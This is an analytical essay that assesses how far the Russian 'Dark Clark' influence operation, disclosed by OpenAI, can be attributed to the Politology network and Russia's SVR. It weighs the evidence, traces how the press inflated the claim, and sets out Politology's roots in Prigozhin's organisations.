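# Attribution of the Dark Clark influence operation to Prigozhin's former network and Russia's SVR

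## The claim and the three judgements it contains

Dark Clark was a covert influence operation (an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) run from Russia and aimed at Latin America. OpenAI made it public on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and announced that it had banned the operators from ChatGPT. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of their work also looked designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They produced fake leaked documents and appear to have controlled a research platform, the Social Research Center (SRC), whose Latin American staff seem not to have known they were working for Russians. The operation is named after "Mia Clark", a fake identity the operators used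 to hire those staff.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work. They had it write up their activities for unspecified superiors, NPR reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI did not name the superiors or their organisation, but it reported signs of a connection to Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. A day later, an analyst combined these signs with reports that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, now runs Politology.

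### Lautman's post

The analyst was Olga Lautman, who publishes the newsletter *Unmasking Russia* on Substack. The headline of her 9 October post, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), continues with "Now Reportedly Run by the SVR". In the body she writes of "a possible connection" to a network that "has reportedly since come under the control of" the SVR. She is saying that the SVR reportedly runs the network, not that it ran Dark Clark. She also tells her readers that OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both Dark Clark and Politology's activities.

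Her post assumes some familiarity with four names.

Prigozhin was a Russian oligarch whose private ventures served Moscow's interests abroad. He founded the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" that tried to influence the 2016 American election. He died in August 2023.

Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group, fought in Ukraine and Syria and across Africa. Lautman notes that after his death most outside attention went to Wagner's future, while the political consultants, propagandists and journalists who had worked alongside the group kept working.

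Politology is a network of such people, active in Africa and Latin America. It also goes by Africa Politology and the Company, or La Compania in Spanish, so it can look like several networks in press coverage.

The SVR is Russia's civilian foreign intelligence agency. It is separate from the GRU, the military intelligence agency, and the FSB, the domestic security service.

### What an attribution can name

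Attribution means working out who is responsible for an operation. Pamment and Smith (2022) wrote a framework for it, *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, for two research centres that work on propaganda and hybrid threats. They reserve the word for a methodical process in which analysts collect evidence, assess it, and approve a conclusion for publication. They contrast this with the worst of current practice, which they call "finger-pointing without any shared supporting evidence".

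*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) lists four degrees of precision in attribution. The least precise identifies only the country where the actors were based. The second ties individuals to an organisation, such as a foreign military, without establishing whether they acted on government policy. In the third, analysts have evidence, such as procurement contracts, that an organisation acted on a government's behalf. The most precise identifies which people did the work, for which organisation, and under whose authority.

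Attributing Dark Clark involves three judgements: which country the operators worked from, which organisation carried out the operation, and which body directed or paid for it. An analyst can be sure of the country without knowing anything about who paid. Lautman states without qualification that Dark Clark was run from Russia, but she calls the connection to Politology "possible" and qualifies the SVR's control of Politology with "reportedly".

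Prigozhin's career shows why the organisation and the body behind it need separate judgements. Pamment and Smith point out that the Russian government did not own the Internet Research Agency, although the agency probably acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions. This arrangement allowed Vladimir Putin to distance himself from what the agency did. Pamment and Smith also criticise phrases like "Kremlin-backed", which writers rarely define and which leave unclear how far the government was involved.

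Jason Healey devised a more careful vocabulary for cyberattacks, a ten-stage "spectrum of state responsibility", which Smith and colleagues have tried on influence operations. Towards the lower end, a government ignores an operation or encourages it. In the middle, it "shapes" the operation through informal contact with the people running it, or "coordinates" it by giving them technical or tactical help, often in secret. Near the top, it orders proxies to act or has its own staff do the work. The higher stages require stronger proof. Officials repeating an operation's themes may be enough to support "encouraged", whereas "ordered" requires evidence of direct command, which is likely to be in private records. Smith and colleagues suggest that the policy response should also vary, with a "state-shaped" campaign perhaps meriting a diplomatic protest and one fully integrated into the state justifying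 sanctions or legal action.

"Run by the SVR", if it is meant literally, belongs near the top of that spectrum. "Linked to" could sit almost anywhere on it.

### The evidence, and who gets to see it

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of the traces an operation leaves behind, such as IP addresses and the registration details of websites; Smith and colleagues add payments. Behavioural evidence concerns method: how the operators create accounts, spread material and cover their tracks, and whether those habits match a known group's. Contextual evidence covers what the operators say, when they say it, and who stands to gain. (There is also a legal and ethical assessment, but it bears on whether to publish a name, and hardly on whose name it is.)

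Very few people can see all of this. The table condenses Pamment and Smith's account of who has access to what.

| Kind of evidence | Anyone, from open sources | The company whose service the operators used | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Data from the company's own systems | Intercepted signals; company data under warrant |
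| Behavioural | Posting, sharing and following patterns | The same, with much fuller account data | The same, plus intercepts and human sources |
| Contextual | Content, language, political setting, who benefits | The same, plus earlier takedowns with suspected links | The same, plus secret political assessments |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. Operators can disguise their location with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. Dark Clark's operators used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Methods are often so generic that many groups share them. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) combines context with behavioural evidence to work out which actor might benefit from an operation. That is a sensible question, but Pamment and Smith warn that an actor can build an operation to look like somebody else's.

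Smith and colleagues rate financial records among the clearest links to whoever controls an operation, because funding is harder to hide than content or habits. Outsiders can rarely obtain these records. This matters greatly for any claim about the SVR, because a directing body need not run accounts or write posts, and the traces it leaves are orders and payments.

Because access is so uneven, most published attributions are second-hand. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, and ten added evidence to an outside attribution. They call second-hand attributions "inherited". Researchers who rely on them often cannot check them. The research firm Graphika, for instance, once said it had too little evidence to confirm a platform's attribution of accounts to Russian military intelligence.

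Lautman's argument relies on two investigations by others. Her knowledge of Dark Clark comes from OpenAI, which can see what the operators typed but has no comparable view of what they did elsewhere. Her account of the SVR comes from Forbidden Stories, a journalists' consortium, and its partners, who worked from Politology's leaked internal documents. Leaks do not fit neatly into the table, since they move an organisation's private records into the first column. Pamment and Smith think leaked data can considerably strengthen a public attribution. Lautman's post can be no better founded than the two investigations it combines, though relying on them is not a fault.

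Analysts' expectations are a further reason for caution. Russia was the country blamed most often in the reports Pamment and Smith sampled, and they suspect this is partly because researchers have become so familiar with Russian methods. A summary of a later framework by Björn Palmertz lists confirmation bias as an acute risk where analysts already expect interference. Prigozhin's name strongly encourages that expectation, since someone who has spent years reading about his trolls will find it easy to see them in the next Russian operation.

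### The argument, premise by premise

Lautman does not lay her reasoning out formally. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

1. People in Russia ran Dark Clark.
2. Those people belong to Politology or work with it.
3. Politology descends from Prigozhin's network.
4. The SVR now runs Politology.

So Dark Clark may be SVR work, carried out through what used to be Prigozhin's network.

Much of the support for the tie to Politology depends on the operators being in Russia. They asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for things that others had connected with it, but an imitator in any country could do that. This behaviour is stronger evidence of a tie when the people doing it write in Russian, work from Russia and send reports up a chain of command.

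The premise that the operators belong to Politology or work with it is the only one that connects the two bodies of evidence. Without it, the journalists' findings about the SVR could be true of Politology and have no bearing on Dark Clark, even if both were Russian operations in the same region. The premise also leaves open whether the operators are Politology's own staff or contractors. If they are staff, whoever controls Politology presumably controls them. Contractors may have other clients, and the SVR's authority over Politology need not extend to their work for those clients.

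The conclusion that the SVR runs Politology depends less on descent from Prigozhin's network than the headline might suggest. The SVR could run Politology even if it did not descend from that network. Nor does descent make SVR control any more probable, because Lautman herself describes Prigozhin as a front for Moscow's "military intelligence and information operations", and military intelligence is the GRU's responsibility. On that account, the SVR would have taken control of the network only later.

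The last premise supports the conclusion only if the SVR was in charge of the network in 2026, when Dark Clark's operators were at work. The argument also requires that the SVR controlled the network's Latin American projects as well as its African ones.

Even if each premise is fairly probable, the conclusion is less probable. Smith and colleagues reproduce a scale on which "likely" means 60 to 79 per cent, "very likely" means 80 per cent or more, and an even chance means 40 to 59 per cent. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that an analyst puts Politology's responsibility for Dark Clark at 65 per cent and the SVR's control of Politology at 85 per cent. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that both are right is 0.65 × 0.85, or about 55 per cent. A "likely" judgement and a "very likely" one then combine to give an even chance, and this does not yet account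 for whether the SVR knew about this particular operation.

That calculation also assumes that Politology ran Dark Clark, which is more than OpenAI said. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor, Antoniuk reported, and said only that evidence suggested connections to Politology. If Politology ran Dark Clark and the SVR runs Politology, then the SVR was responsible, at least through an intermediary. But two groups can be connected because they share a former employee, a supplier or a target, and a similar connection between one of them and an intelligence service would reveal almost nothing about the other. Attributing Dark Clark to the SVR therefore requires showing that the connections amount to control or membership.

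Some later coverage skipped this step. On 10 November the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews reported in *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* that, according to the researchers, Politology had conducted the campaign. The site was relaying an item from GuildHall, which had relied on another outlet, Secpost. In its summary of Alexander Dubrovsky's (Дубровский) article *"Темная Кларк" Кремля*, Radio Svoboda, the Russian-language service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, says that Russia's "special services" invented Mia Clark.

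## What OpenAI found and where its attribution stops

Most of what OpenAI knows about Dark Clark comes from the operators' own paperwork. Antoniuk reported that they wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. According to Lautman, they used it to translate and edit material and to draft reports for their superiors. OpenAI could read those drafts, but the drafts mostly described work done outside ChatGPT, and the operators wanted to impress their superiors.

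### What OpenAI could and could not see

A company that runs a chatbot has its users' prompts, any text or files they supply, the model's answers, account records, and connection data such as the address each user connects from. The operators used VPNs, which made the addresses less useful. Writing in Russian doesn't prove that they were in Russia, since millions of people elsewhere speak the language. It is possible that someone was trying to frame Russia, but this seems unlikely, because they would have had to write routine office memos in Russian on private accounts and hope that OpenAI's investigators would find them.

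In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of the company's findings. OpenAI therefore learned from the memos about schemes that the operators had carried out mostly by other means, including a research centre with paid staff and emails to schools. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that these "underlings" were using AI to do less work and that doing so helped get them caught.

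OpenAI could see only part of the operation. It had no access to the operators' email accounts, where it might have seen fake messages being sent or schools replying. It also could not see the payments to the research centre's staff or tell who received the reports.

Operators may also use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor behind "A2Z", an influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI linked this actor to a second operation only after Anthropic published findings exposing it. OpenAI also acknowledged a "gray zone" in which it cannot tell from prompts and answers alone whether a user is doing anything wrong. A request to polish a report for the boss would normally fall in this zone.

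OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence of the campaigns the operators described. Some of the operators' claims were well supported, some were only partly supported, and some were false.

### The Social Research Center

Antoniuk reported that the SRC presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. According to Lautman, the operators, using the name Mia Clark, also paid its researchers' salaries and directed their work. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles that the centre published, many of them original research.

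Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". This is an inference, because investigators can't observe what somebody knows. The invention of Mia Clark as an employer supports it, since operators have little need of a fake employer if the staff already know who they are working for.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had exposed another Russian front, a fake think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's August 2026 account described a website of copied and misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. Much more effort went into the SRC, which had real researchers doing real research.

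It is unclear what the operators gained from this, since a study of Indian communities in Latin America does nothing to damage Ukraine. They may have wanted a respectable outlet in reserve or a way to meet local experts, but that is a guess. The centre's subject does not show who owns it.

The SRC's payroll might help identify its backer, since salaries leave payment records. The SRC's work also suggests that the backer was willing to pay for months of activity with no immediate propaganda value, which makes a lone prankster or a small group of enthusiasts less likely. The backer could still be an intelligence service, a ministry, a rich businessman or a commercial client. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI has shared information on the case with the relevant authorities. An authority with legal powers could trace the money further than OpenAI can.

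### The emails to schools in Lima

The case that spread furthest began in May 2026, when the operators, by their own account, emailed schools in Lima from a fake address for the city's Regional Directorate of Education. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera.

Bandera led a nationalist movement that fought for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him for it, but other people, especially in Poland, revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Lautman notes that Moscow has used his name for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. A Peruvian school celebrating Bandera would look like evidence that Ukraine was exporting his ideas.

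BlackSeaNews dates the instructions to 21 May and says they told schools to spend 10 to 15 minutes honouring three Ukrainian political figures to mark a "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". No such national day existed, but the United Nations marks a day for cultural diversity on 21 May, which may have made the invention easier to believe. The request was also small and appeared to come from an office that schools are used to obeying.

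The operators told their superiors that some schools complied and sent back photographs. According to NPR, the Peruvian outlet Extra reported on an event at one school. The event took place in a Lima classroom and lasted a quarter of an hour. The story then reached Poland, where a 2 July article in Myśl Polska, which NPR links to, carried a headline casting Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as continuing Bandera's work. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

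BlackSeaNews reported that the hoax came to light only about two months after the emails, when the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. If that timing is right, the Polish article appeared before the public had reason to doubt that the school had organised the event in good faith.

The operators' story and the outside evidence match unevenly:

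| What the operators reported | What others found |
|---|---|
| They emailed schools in the education directorate's name | Peru's education ministry warned of the hoax, as BlackSeaNews relays; the warning is not known to have identified the sender |
| Schools held the events | Extra reported one, according to NPR |
| Schools sent back photographs | No outside confirmation in the coverage by NPR, Bot Mutiny or Lautman |
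| They got stories into the Peruvian and Polish press | OpenAI found matching articles; this does not show that the operators arranged them |
| A politician reacted | OpenAI confirmed that a Polish member of the European Parliament had done so |

The articles show that the event took place and that people argued about it, but not who sent the email. The operators could have read about the controversy and then claimed credit for it in a memo, and they did claim credit for other people's work.

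The date of the memo would help to settle this. If the operators described the fake email before the ministry's warning, they knew about it before the public did, which would be strong evidence that they wrote it. If they described it later, they could have learned of it from the news. OpenAI evidently accepted that the hoax was theirs, since it wrote of "the Russian fake" in its own voice. NPR reports that nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia, so attributing the Lima emails to Russians depends heavily on OpenAI's reading of its own data.

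### Ecuador, forged leaks and borrowed successes

The operators appear to have played a similar trick in Ecuador, though it did not involve Bandera. BlackSeaNews reported that fake directives in the name of the education authorities led some schools to hold ceremonies swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. The ceremonies caused a scandal in regional media, and the education minister publicly condemned them. The aim was presumably to embarrass Noboa by making him look like the object of a personality cult shared with a foreign mercenary boss.

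BlackSeaNews is a weak source for these details because its report is several removes from the original source. But the method closely matches the Lima case. In both countries, someone used an education authority's name and relied on real schools to carry out the rest of the operation. This is some evidence that one group was behind both, though others could easily copy the method.

The forgeries are better evidence of what the operators did themselves. According to Antoniuk, they used ChatGPT to produce audio scripts and documents made to look like leaks, and some of this material later appeared online. OpenAI could see the fakes being made on its own service and compare them with what appeared in public, so it did not have to rely on other sources. Some of the resulting stories spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. A fact-check normally establishes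 only that a claim is false and that enough people have seen it to make a correction worthwhile. Combined with a draft from the operators' account, it also helps to trace the claim from its inventor to the public.

The operators' other claims are much less reliable. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny quotes its warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". According to BlackSeaNews, the successes they reported included a fabricated story about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine and rumours that Bolivian banks would limit cash withdrawals. They also asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own.

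That last request undermines their claims of authorship as well as their claims of impact, because it shows they were looking for incidents to take credit for. Some of the signs that point towards Politology are claims of authorship for stories that others had already linked to the network.

### What the Category 5 rating measures

OpenAI gave Dark Clark a rating of 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The categories run as follows:

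1. The operation stays on one platform and within the community where it began.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them.
3. It spreads on several platforms but does not reach mainstream media.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

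OpenAI's ratings have generally been low. None of the first five operations it exposed, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5. The Iranian operation it exposed on the same day was rated 4 for articles that real outlets published and 2 for social media comments that hardly anybody noticed.

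The difference fits a pattern OpenAI sees across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake social media accounts. Dark Clark's operators didn't need a large following of their own in Lima, because journalists reported the schools' event to their own audiences.

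An earlier case shows what sort of evidence OpenAI uses to rate an operation. OpenAI at first put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) returned to the operation, it assessed the audience by counting followers, retweets and views. The main X account of Newstop Africa, one of the operation's brands, had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The brand's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no evidence that anybody had re-shared them or that the media had cited them.

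NPR reported that Dark Clark's high rating reflects a political figure's public response. This is a fairly thin basis, since one politician reacted to one story. NPR reported that a Polish article prompted the reaction, whereas Bot Mutiny reported that some of the articles included it. If a journalist asked the politician for a comment and printed it in the same article, the reaction is weaker evidence that the story had spread by itself. The entry ban was also only a proposal from one member of parliament, which is some way short of the policy response required for Category 6.

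None of this bears much on who was responsible. A teenager with a list of school email addresses could have carried out the Lima hoax and, with the same luck in Poland, received the same rating. The complexity described in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) does not establish state backing either. Complexity does give some indication of resources, so the SRC's paid staff are more informative than the Category 5 rating, but many organisations in Russia can afford a few researchers' salaries.

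### The attribution itself

OpenAI said the accounts originated in Russia and used the phrase "a Russian operation" without qualification. It was a little more guarded in August, when it wrote that the accounts behind the Burke Institute "very likely originated" there.

OpenAI found signs that the operation was connected to Politology, but could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both. Smith and colleagues describe four degrees of precision in attribution. OpenAI's attribution reaches the first degree, which identifies a country, and provides a lead towards the second.

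OpenAI's phrase "could not determine" leaves the main possibilities open. The operators might have been Politology's employees or contractors, or they might have belonged to a rival outfit that followed its work closely and wanted some of the credit. OpenAI did not rule out Politology as the author, so its caution is not evidence against the connection, though the connection remains unproven.

The memos to a superior do not settle the matter either. They show that the operators answered to somebody, but contractors write progress reports for clients just as employees do for managers. In the Iranian case, OpenAI said that the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", although it could not identify the actor.

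OpenAI also likened the SRC to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, NPR reported. This behavioural evidence is weak by itself. Press coverage made the 2020 operation's methods public, so anyone could have imitated them. Former employees of the agency could also have taken the idea to a new employer. The resemblance makes a connection to Prigozhin's old circle a little more probable but doesn't identify anyone in it.

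There is no sign that OpenAI attributed Dark Clark to the SVR or tried to establish who controls Politology. NPR, Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny describe OpenAI's findings without mentioning the SVR. Lautman had good reason to quote OpenAI on the agency if it had offered a view, but relies on Forbidden Stories instead.

### How the attribution changed in the press

Outlets that worked directly from OpenAI's report mostly claimed no more than it did. Antoniuk, writing for The Record, a cybersecurity news site, kept OpenAI's reservations and described Politology only as an organisation that "has been reported to be a successor" to Prigozhin's operations. NPR and Bot Mutiny were more cautious and did not mention Politology. Both said that the operators were Russian and answered to somebody unknown. NPR mentioned Prigozhin only in the comparison with 2020.

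As outlets repeated the story, they stated the attribution with more certainty and gave AI a larger role. BlackSeaNews, at the end of one such chain of reports, turned the possible connection to Politology into a claim that Politology was behind the operation. OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. BlackSeaNews wrote that AI had considerably improved the natural language, scale and speed of such operations, and that Dark Clark's operators had used it to plan and to create high-quality Spanish content. Little of this is compatible with the operators' workload, which consisted mainly of internal reports.

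Radio Svoboda made a different mistake. Its summary of Дубровский's article aptly describes ChatGPT as the operators' "digital secretary", but it calls Mia Clark an invented spy, when she was an invented employer. It also calls her creators "special services". Readers could easily take that term to include the SVR and assume OpenAI had found that the agency was involved in the operation.

These errors are easy to make because each version sounds like a slightly shorter form of the one before. They can mislead anyone counting sources, since several articles that name Politology as the author may look like independent support, but all of them go back to a single report whose investigators declined to make that claim.

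## Whether Politology descends from Prigozhin's network

Lautman writes that Politology "previously operated under Yevgeny Prigozhin". This premise is well supported, partly because some of the evidence dates from Prigozhin's lifetime and doesn't come from leaked documents. But it is easy to overstate, because Prigozhin ran several organisations and Politology continues the work of one of those organisations. They went to different heirs after he died in a plane crash on 23 August 2023.

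### How Prigozhin divided the work

Wagner, the fighting force in Prigozhin's network, dates from Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, according to Mapping Militants, a research project that profiles armed groups. Prigozhin built gold, timber and oil businesses around Wagner, as the conflict monitor ACLED describes in *The Wagner Group's new life after the death of Yevgeny Prigozhin* (2024). His Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts. From about 2018 he also sent political consultants abroad, mostly to Africa, and these consultants became Africa Politology.

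In Sudan they tried to keep President Omar al-Bashir in power until his overthrow in 2019. In 2023 they were still making legal, diplomatic and political efforts to get him released, according to an internal document from that year quoted in *Sixty Russian agents identified*, a Forbidden Stories investigation (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026). One of the longest-serving agents, Taras Pribyshin, also carried out missions in Madagascar and Zimbabwe.

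In the Central African Republic, the consultants protected Wagner's reputation. According to American officials quoted by All Eyes on Wagner, the website of the investigative group INPACT, their tasks there and in Mali included discrediting the United Nations and suing news outlets that reported on the consequences of Wagner's activities. The consultants did much of their work in the Central African Republic through local people. The journalist Ephrem Yalike told Forbidden Stories that he had worked for two and a half years for Russians he knew only by nicknames.

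The consultants and the trolls overlapped to some extent. Layan and colleagues write that Politology "partly initiated" the troll factory, although they give no details. They also found that a Politology employee was ordering fake Facebook accounts in August 2024, with a list of African names for the profiles. Still, Politology descends mainly from the consultants. This weakens one of the clues about Dark Clark, since the 2020 operation that OpenAI compared with the Social Research Center had links to the Internet Research Agency, the troll factory.

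### The sanctions and the rent invoice

In January 2023 the United States sanctioned Africa Politology for acting "for or on behalf of, directly or indirectly, Prigozhin". This is valuable evidence because it predates Prigozhin's death by seven months and journalists' reporting on Politology's internal documents by three years, so American officials cannot have taken the connection from that reporting. However, outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the finding.

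An address ties Africa Politology, the sanctioned organisation, to the network that journalists exposed in 2026. Their main source was the Continent leak, 76 internal documents from 2023 and 2024 sent anonymously to the newspaper The Continent. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the documents include a January 2024 rent invoice for room 330 in a business centre on Bolshoi Prospekt in St Petersburg. Artem Gorny, who ran Politology's back office, was paying the rent of 147,912 roubles. The US Treasury had associated the same address with Africa Politology a year earlier.

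All Eyes on Wagner do not say whether the American listing includes the room number. If only the building matches, the address is weak evidence on its own, because a business centre has many tenants. But Gorny had also worked on Prigozhin's Sudan project, which makes coincidence unlikely.

The network is hard to trace by its address because it changes offices. In February 2024 Gorny ordered a removal van to take furniture across the river to 8A Pirogova Lane. Dozens of taxi trips and a company registration indicate that the new headquarters was there. Two years later Politology was preparing to move again because journalists had published its location, according to internal memos described in All Eyes on Wagner's *Breached* (2026).

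### The three men in charge

The leaders' careers are stronger evidence than the address. Sergei Mashkevich, Sergei Klyukin and Gorny all worked for Prigozhin in Sudan and were running Politology after his death.

| | Work under Prigozhin | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mashkevich | Head of the Sudan project from 2019; head of the African back office until at least 2022 | Head of Politology |
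| Klyukin | Head of the sociological department for Sudan; one of the leaders of the Khartoum headquarters | Head of analysis, with 34 specialists covering 15 countries |
| Gorny | Deputy head of the Sudan project | Head of the St Petersburg back office |

Some of this information comes from sources other than the leak. All Eyes on Wagner found in Russian databases that Mashkevich had worked for the Russian president's Administrative Department from 2015 to 2018. The information about Klyukin's role in Khartoum comes from the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, as reported in IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026).

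The crash helps to explain why the consultancy survived so well. Wagner's founder, Dmitri Utkin, was on Prigozhin's plane, and so was Valery Chekalov, a key organiser of Wagner's logistics in Africa, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Both organisations lost their owner, but Wagner also lost two of its most important managers, while the consultancy kept the people who ran it.

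Politology's staff biographies also treat the organisation as continuous, evidently counting years under Prigozhin as service with the current employer. According to the biographies, the most senior agents joined "the Company" in 2013 or 2014, and Mashkevich and Klyukin have worked for it since 2018.

### Seventeen agents out of sixty

The connection to Prigozhin is harder to see lower in the organization. Layan and colleagues identified more than 60 agents and found that at least 17 had previously worked for Prigozhin. About 43, or roughly seven in ten, have no known history of working for him.

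Some of the 17 are well known. Maxim Shugaley and his interpreter, Samer Sueifa, went to prison in Libya in 2019 on accusations of election interference, and Prigozhin financed an action film that made Shugaley a hero in Russia. Both men were working in Chad in 2024 when the authorities there imprisoned them again. Yulia Berg, whom the United States sanctioned in 2021 for interfering in foreign elections, appears in the leak on a plane ticket from Johannesburg dated March 2024.

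The 43 people with "no known Prigozhin past" may include some who joined after his death and others who worked for him without leaving a trace that journalists could find. Dmitry Volkov, who led the network's mission in Bolivia, was unknown to specialists in Russian disinformation before the leak, yet Politology had hired him in February 2023. Prigozhin was still alive and, according to the American sanctions, the organisation was working for him, so Volkov spent about six months in his service. Layan and colleagues do not explain whether they count people like Volkov among the 17. If they don't, the true number of people with a Prigozhin past is higher.

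The figure of 17 out of 60 may also overstate the share of veterans, because people whom governments have sanctioned or journalists have already exposed are the easiest to recognise in a leaked file. Politology had 98 agents in May 2024, so dozens remain unidentified, and newcomers are probably more common among them. Veterans clearly run the network, but they may well be a minority of the staff.

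### The part of Wagner that went to the defence ministry

"Wagner's successor" can also refer to Africa Corps, a separate organisation from Politology. The Russian defence ministry created Africa Corps after Prigozhin's death to replace Wagner in Africa. Nordsint and the Russian outlet Verstka found that it took over many of Wagner's mercenaries, as well as its recruiters. ACLED describes Africa Corps as a much more direct extension of the ministry than Wagner was, and more focused on security and military operations. Politology, by contrast, employs analysts, campaign strategists and people who buy media coverage.

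Wagner itself survived for a time after Prigozhin's mutiny of June 2023, when he marched his men towards Moscow. Marten (2024), in *Where's Wagner Now?*, found it "alive and well" a year later, under stricter management and recruiting for Africa again.

Politology remained close to what was left of Wagner and sometimes sided with it against the defence ministry. A strategy paper from the Continent leak calls for the SVR to stop the ministry from obstructing Wagner's people in the Central African Republic and Libya. The memos that All Eyes on Wagner reported in October 2026 mention a long-running project that serves Wagner in the Central African Republic. Politology planned to isolate this project from its other work, so the two were not fully separate as late as spring 2026.

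### What the Angolan court established

Prosecutors in Angola did not distinguish between Politology and Africa Corps. Their case began in August 2025, when police in Luanda arrested Igor Ratchin, a Russian political consultant, and Lev Lakshtanov, his translator. A few days earlier, protests over fuel prices had turned into riots in which 22 people died, by the interior ministry's count, according to *Angola jails two Russians following deadly unrest* (2026), an AFP report on Citizen Digital. Prosecutors accused the two men of stirring up the unrest, spreading disinformation and trying to interfere in the 2027 election. The men denied any connection to Wagner or the Russian state and said they were setting up a Russian cultural centre.

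On 21 July 2026 the court sentenced Ratchin to 11 years in prison and Lakshtanov to eight. It found them guilty on four of 11 charges: criminal association, espionage, terrorism and illegal retention of currency. Going by the list in allAfrica's *Angola: When Politics Becomes a Crime in Angola*, the charges that failed included financing terrorism, corruption and influence peddling. The court gave one of their two Angolan co-defendants a suspended sentence and acquitted the other. Prosecutors appealed immediately, so the verdict was not final.

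The verdict adds little to what is known about the network's origins. *Two Russians handed down jail terms for terrorism and spying in Angola*, a BBC report carried by Graphic Online, attributes the description of Politology as a network that emerged from Wagner to the indictment. A conviction for espionage does not mean that the judges accepted everything the prosecutors wrote about Russian organisations.

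The indictment is not a reliable guide to them either. The BBC found misspellings and apparent factual errors in it. allAfrica's *Angola: A Spy Network That Exists Only On Paper* (2026), a hostile analysis from before the trial, quotes a passage in which a paramilitary body called "Africa Org" inherits Wagner's African assets and works through Politology. The prosecutors then describe Africa Corps. Their account seems to place Politology with Russia's defence ministry, which conflicts with the reports that the SVR runs it.

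Evidence published a month after the same analysis makes its description of the network as "imaginary" hard to maintain. Radio France Internationale, a partner in the Forbidden Stories investigation, reported in allAfrica's *Angola: Désinformation russe au pays* (2026) that the investigation identified Ratchin as Politology's project manager for Angola. Politology's accounts also record $3,400 for graffiti and a demonstration in Angola against a planned visit by President Biden. This is better evidence of what the network did in Angola than anything reported from the trial.

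Politology's security staff appear to have regarded the accused as colleagues. In a memo of 24 March 2026, they complained that stolen information had reached third parties and led to accusations in Angola, Argentina and the Dominican Republic. If they were right, the Angolan authorities may have acted on information from the same breach that supplied the journalists. In that case, the prosecution and the press investigation would not independently confirm that Ratchin worked for Politology.

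### In what sense Politology is a successor

If having the same people makes an organisation a successor, Politology qualifies through its leaders, but other organisations qualify too. African Initiative, a Russian news agency most active in Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, also reportedly employs former Wagner staff (Meduza, *A year after Yevgeny Prigozhin's death, Russia's influence campaign in Africa continues*, 2024). Finding one of Prigozhin's former employees behind an influence operation would therefore not be enough to show that Politology was responsible.

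Politology's methods are even less distinctive. In 2024 it was still commissioning polls, paying for articles and staging protests. That February it organised a rally in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, where 50 motorcyclists carried signs with slogans such as "The Central African Republic Supports Trump". IStories put the cost of this and several similar events at about $57,000. This resembles the work of Prigozhin's consultants, but also that of many others in the trade. Ivan Klyszcz, a researcher on Russia's role in Africa who examined the leaked files, thought they showed "a political consultancy and strategic communications firm".

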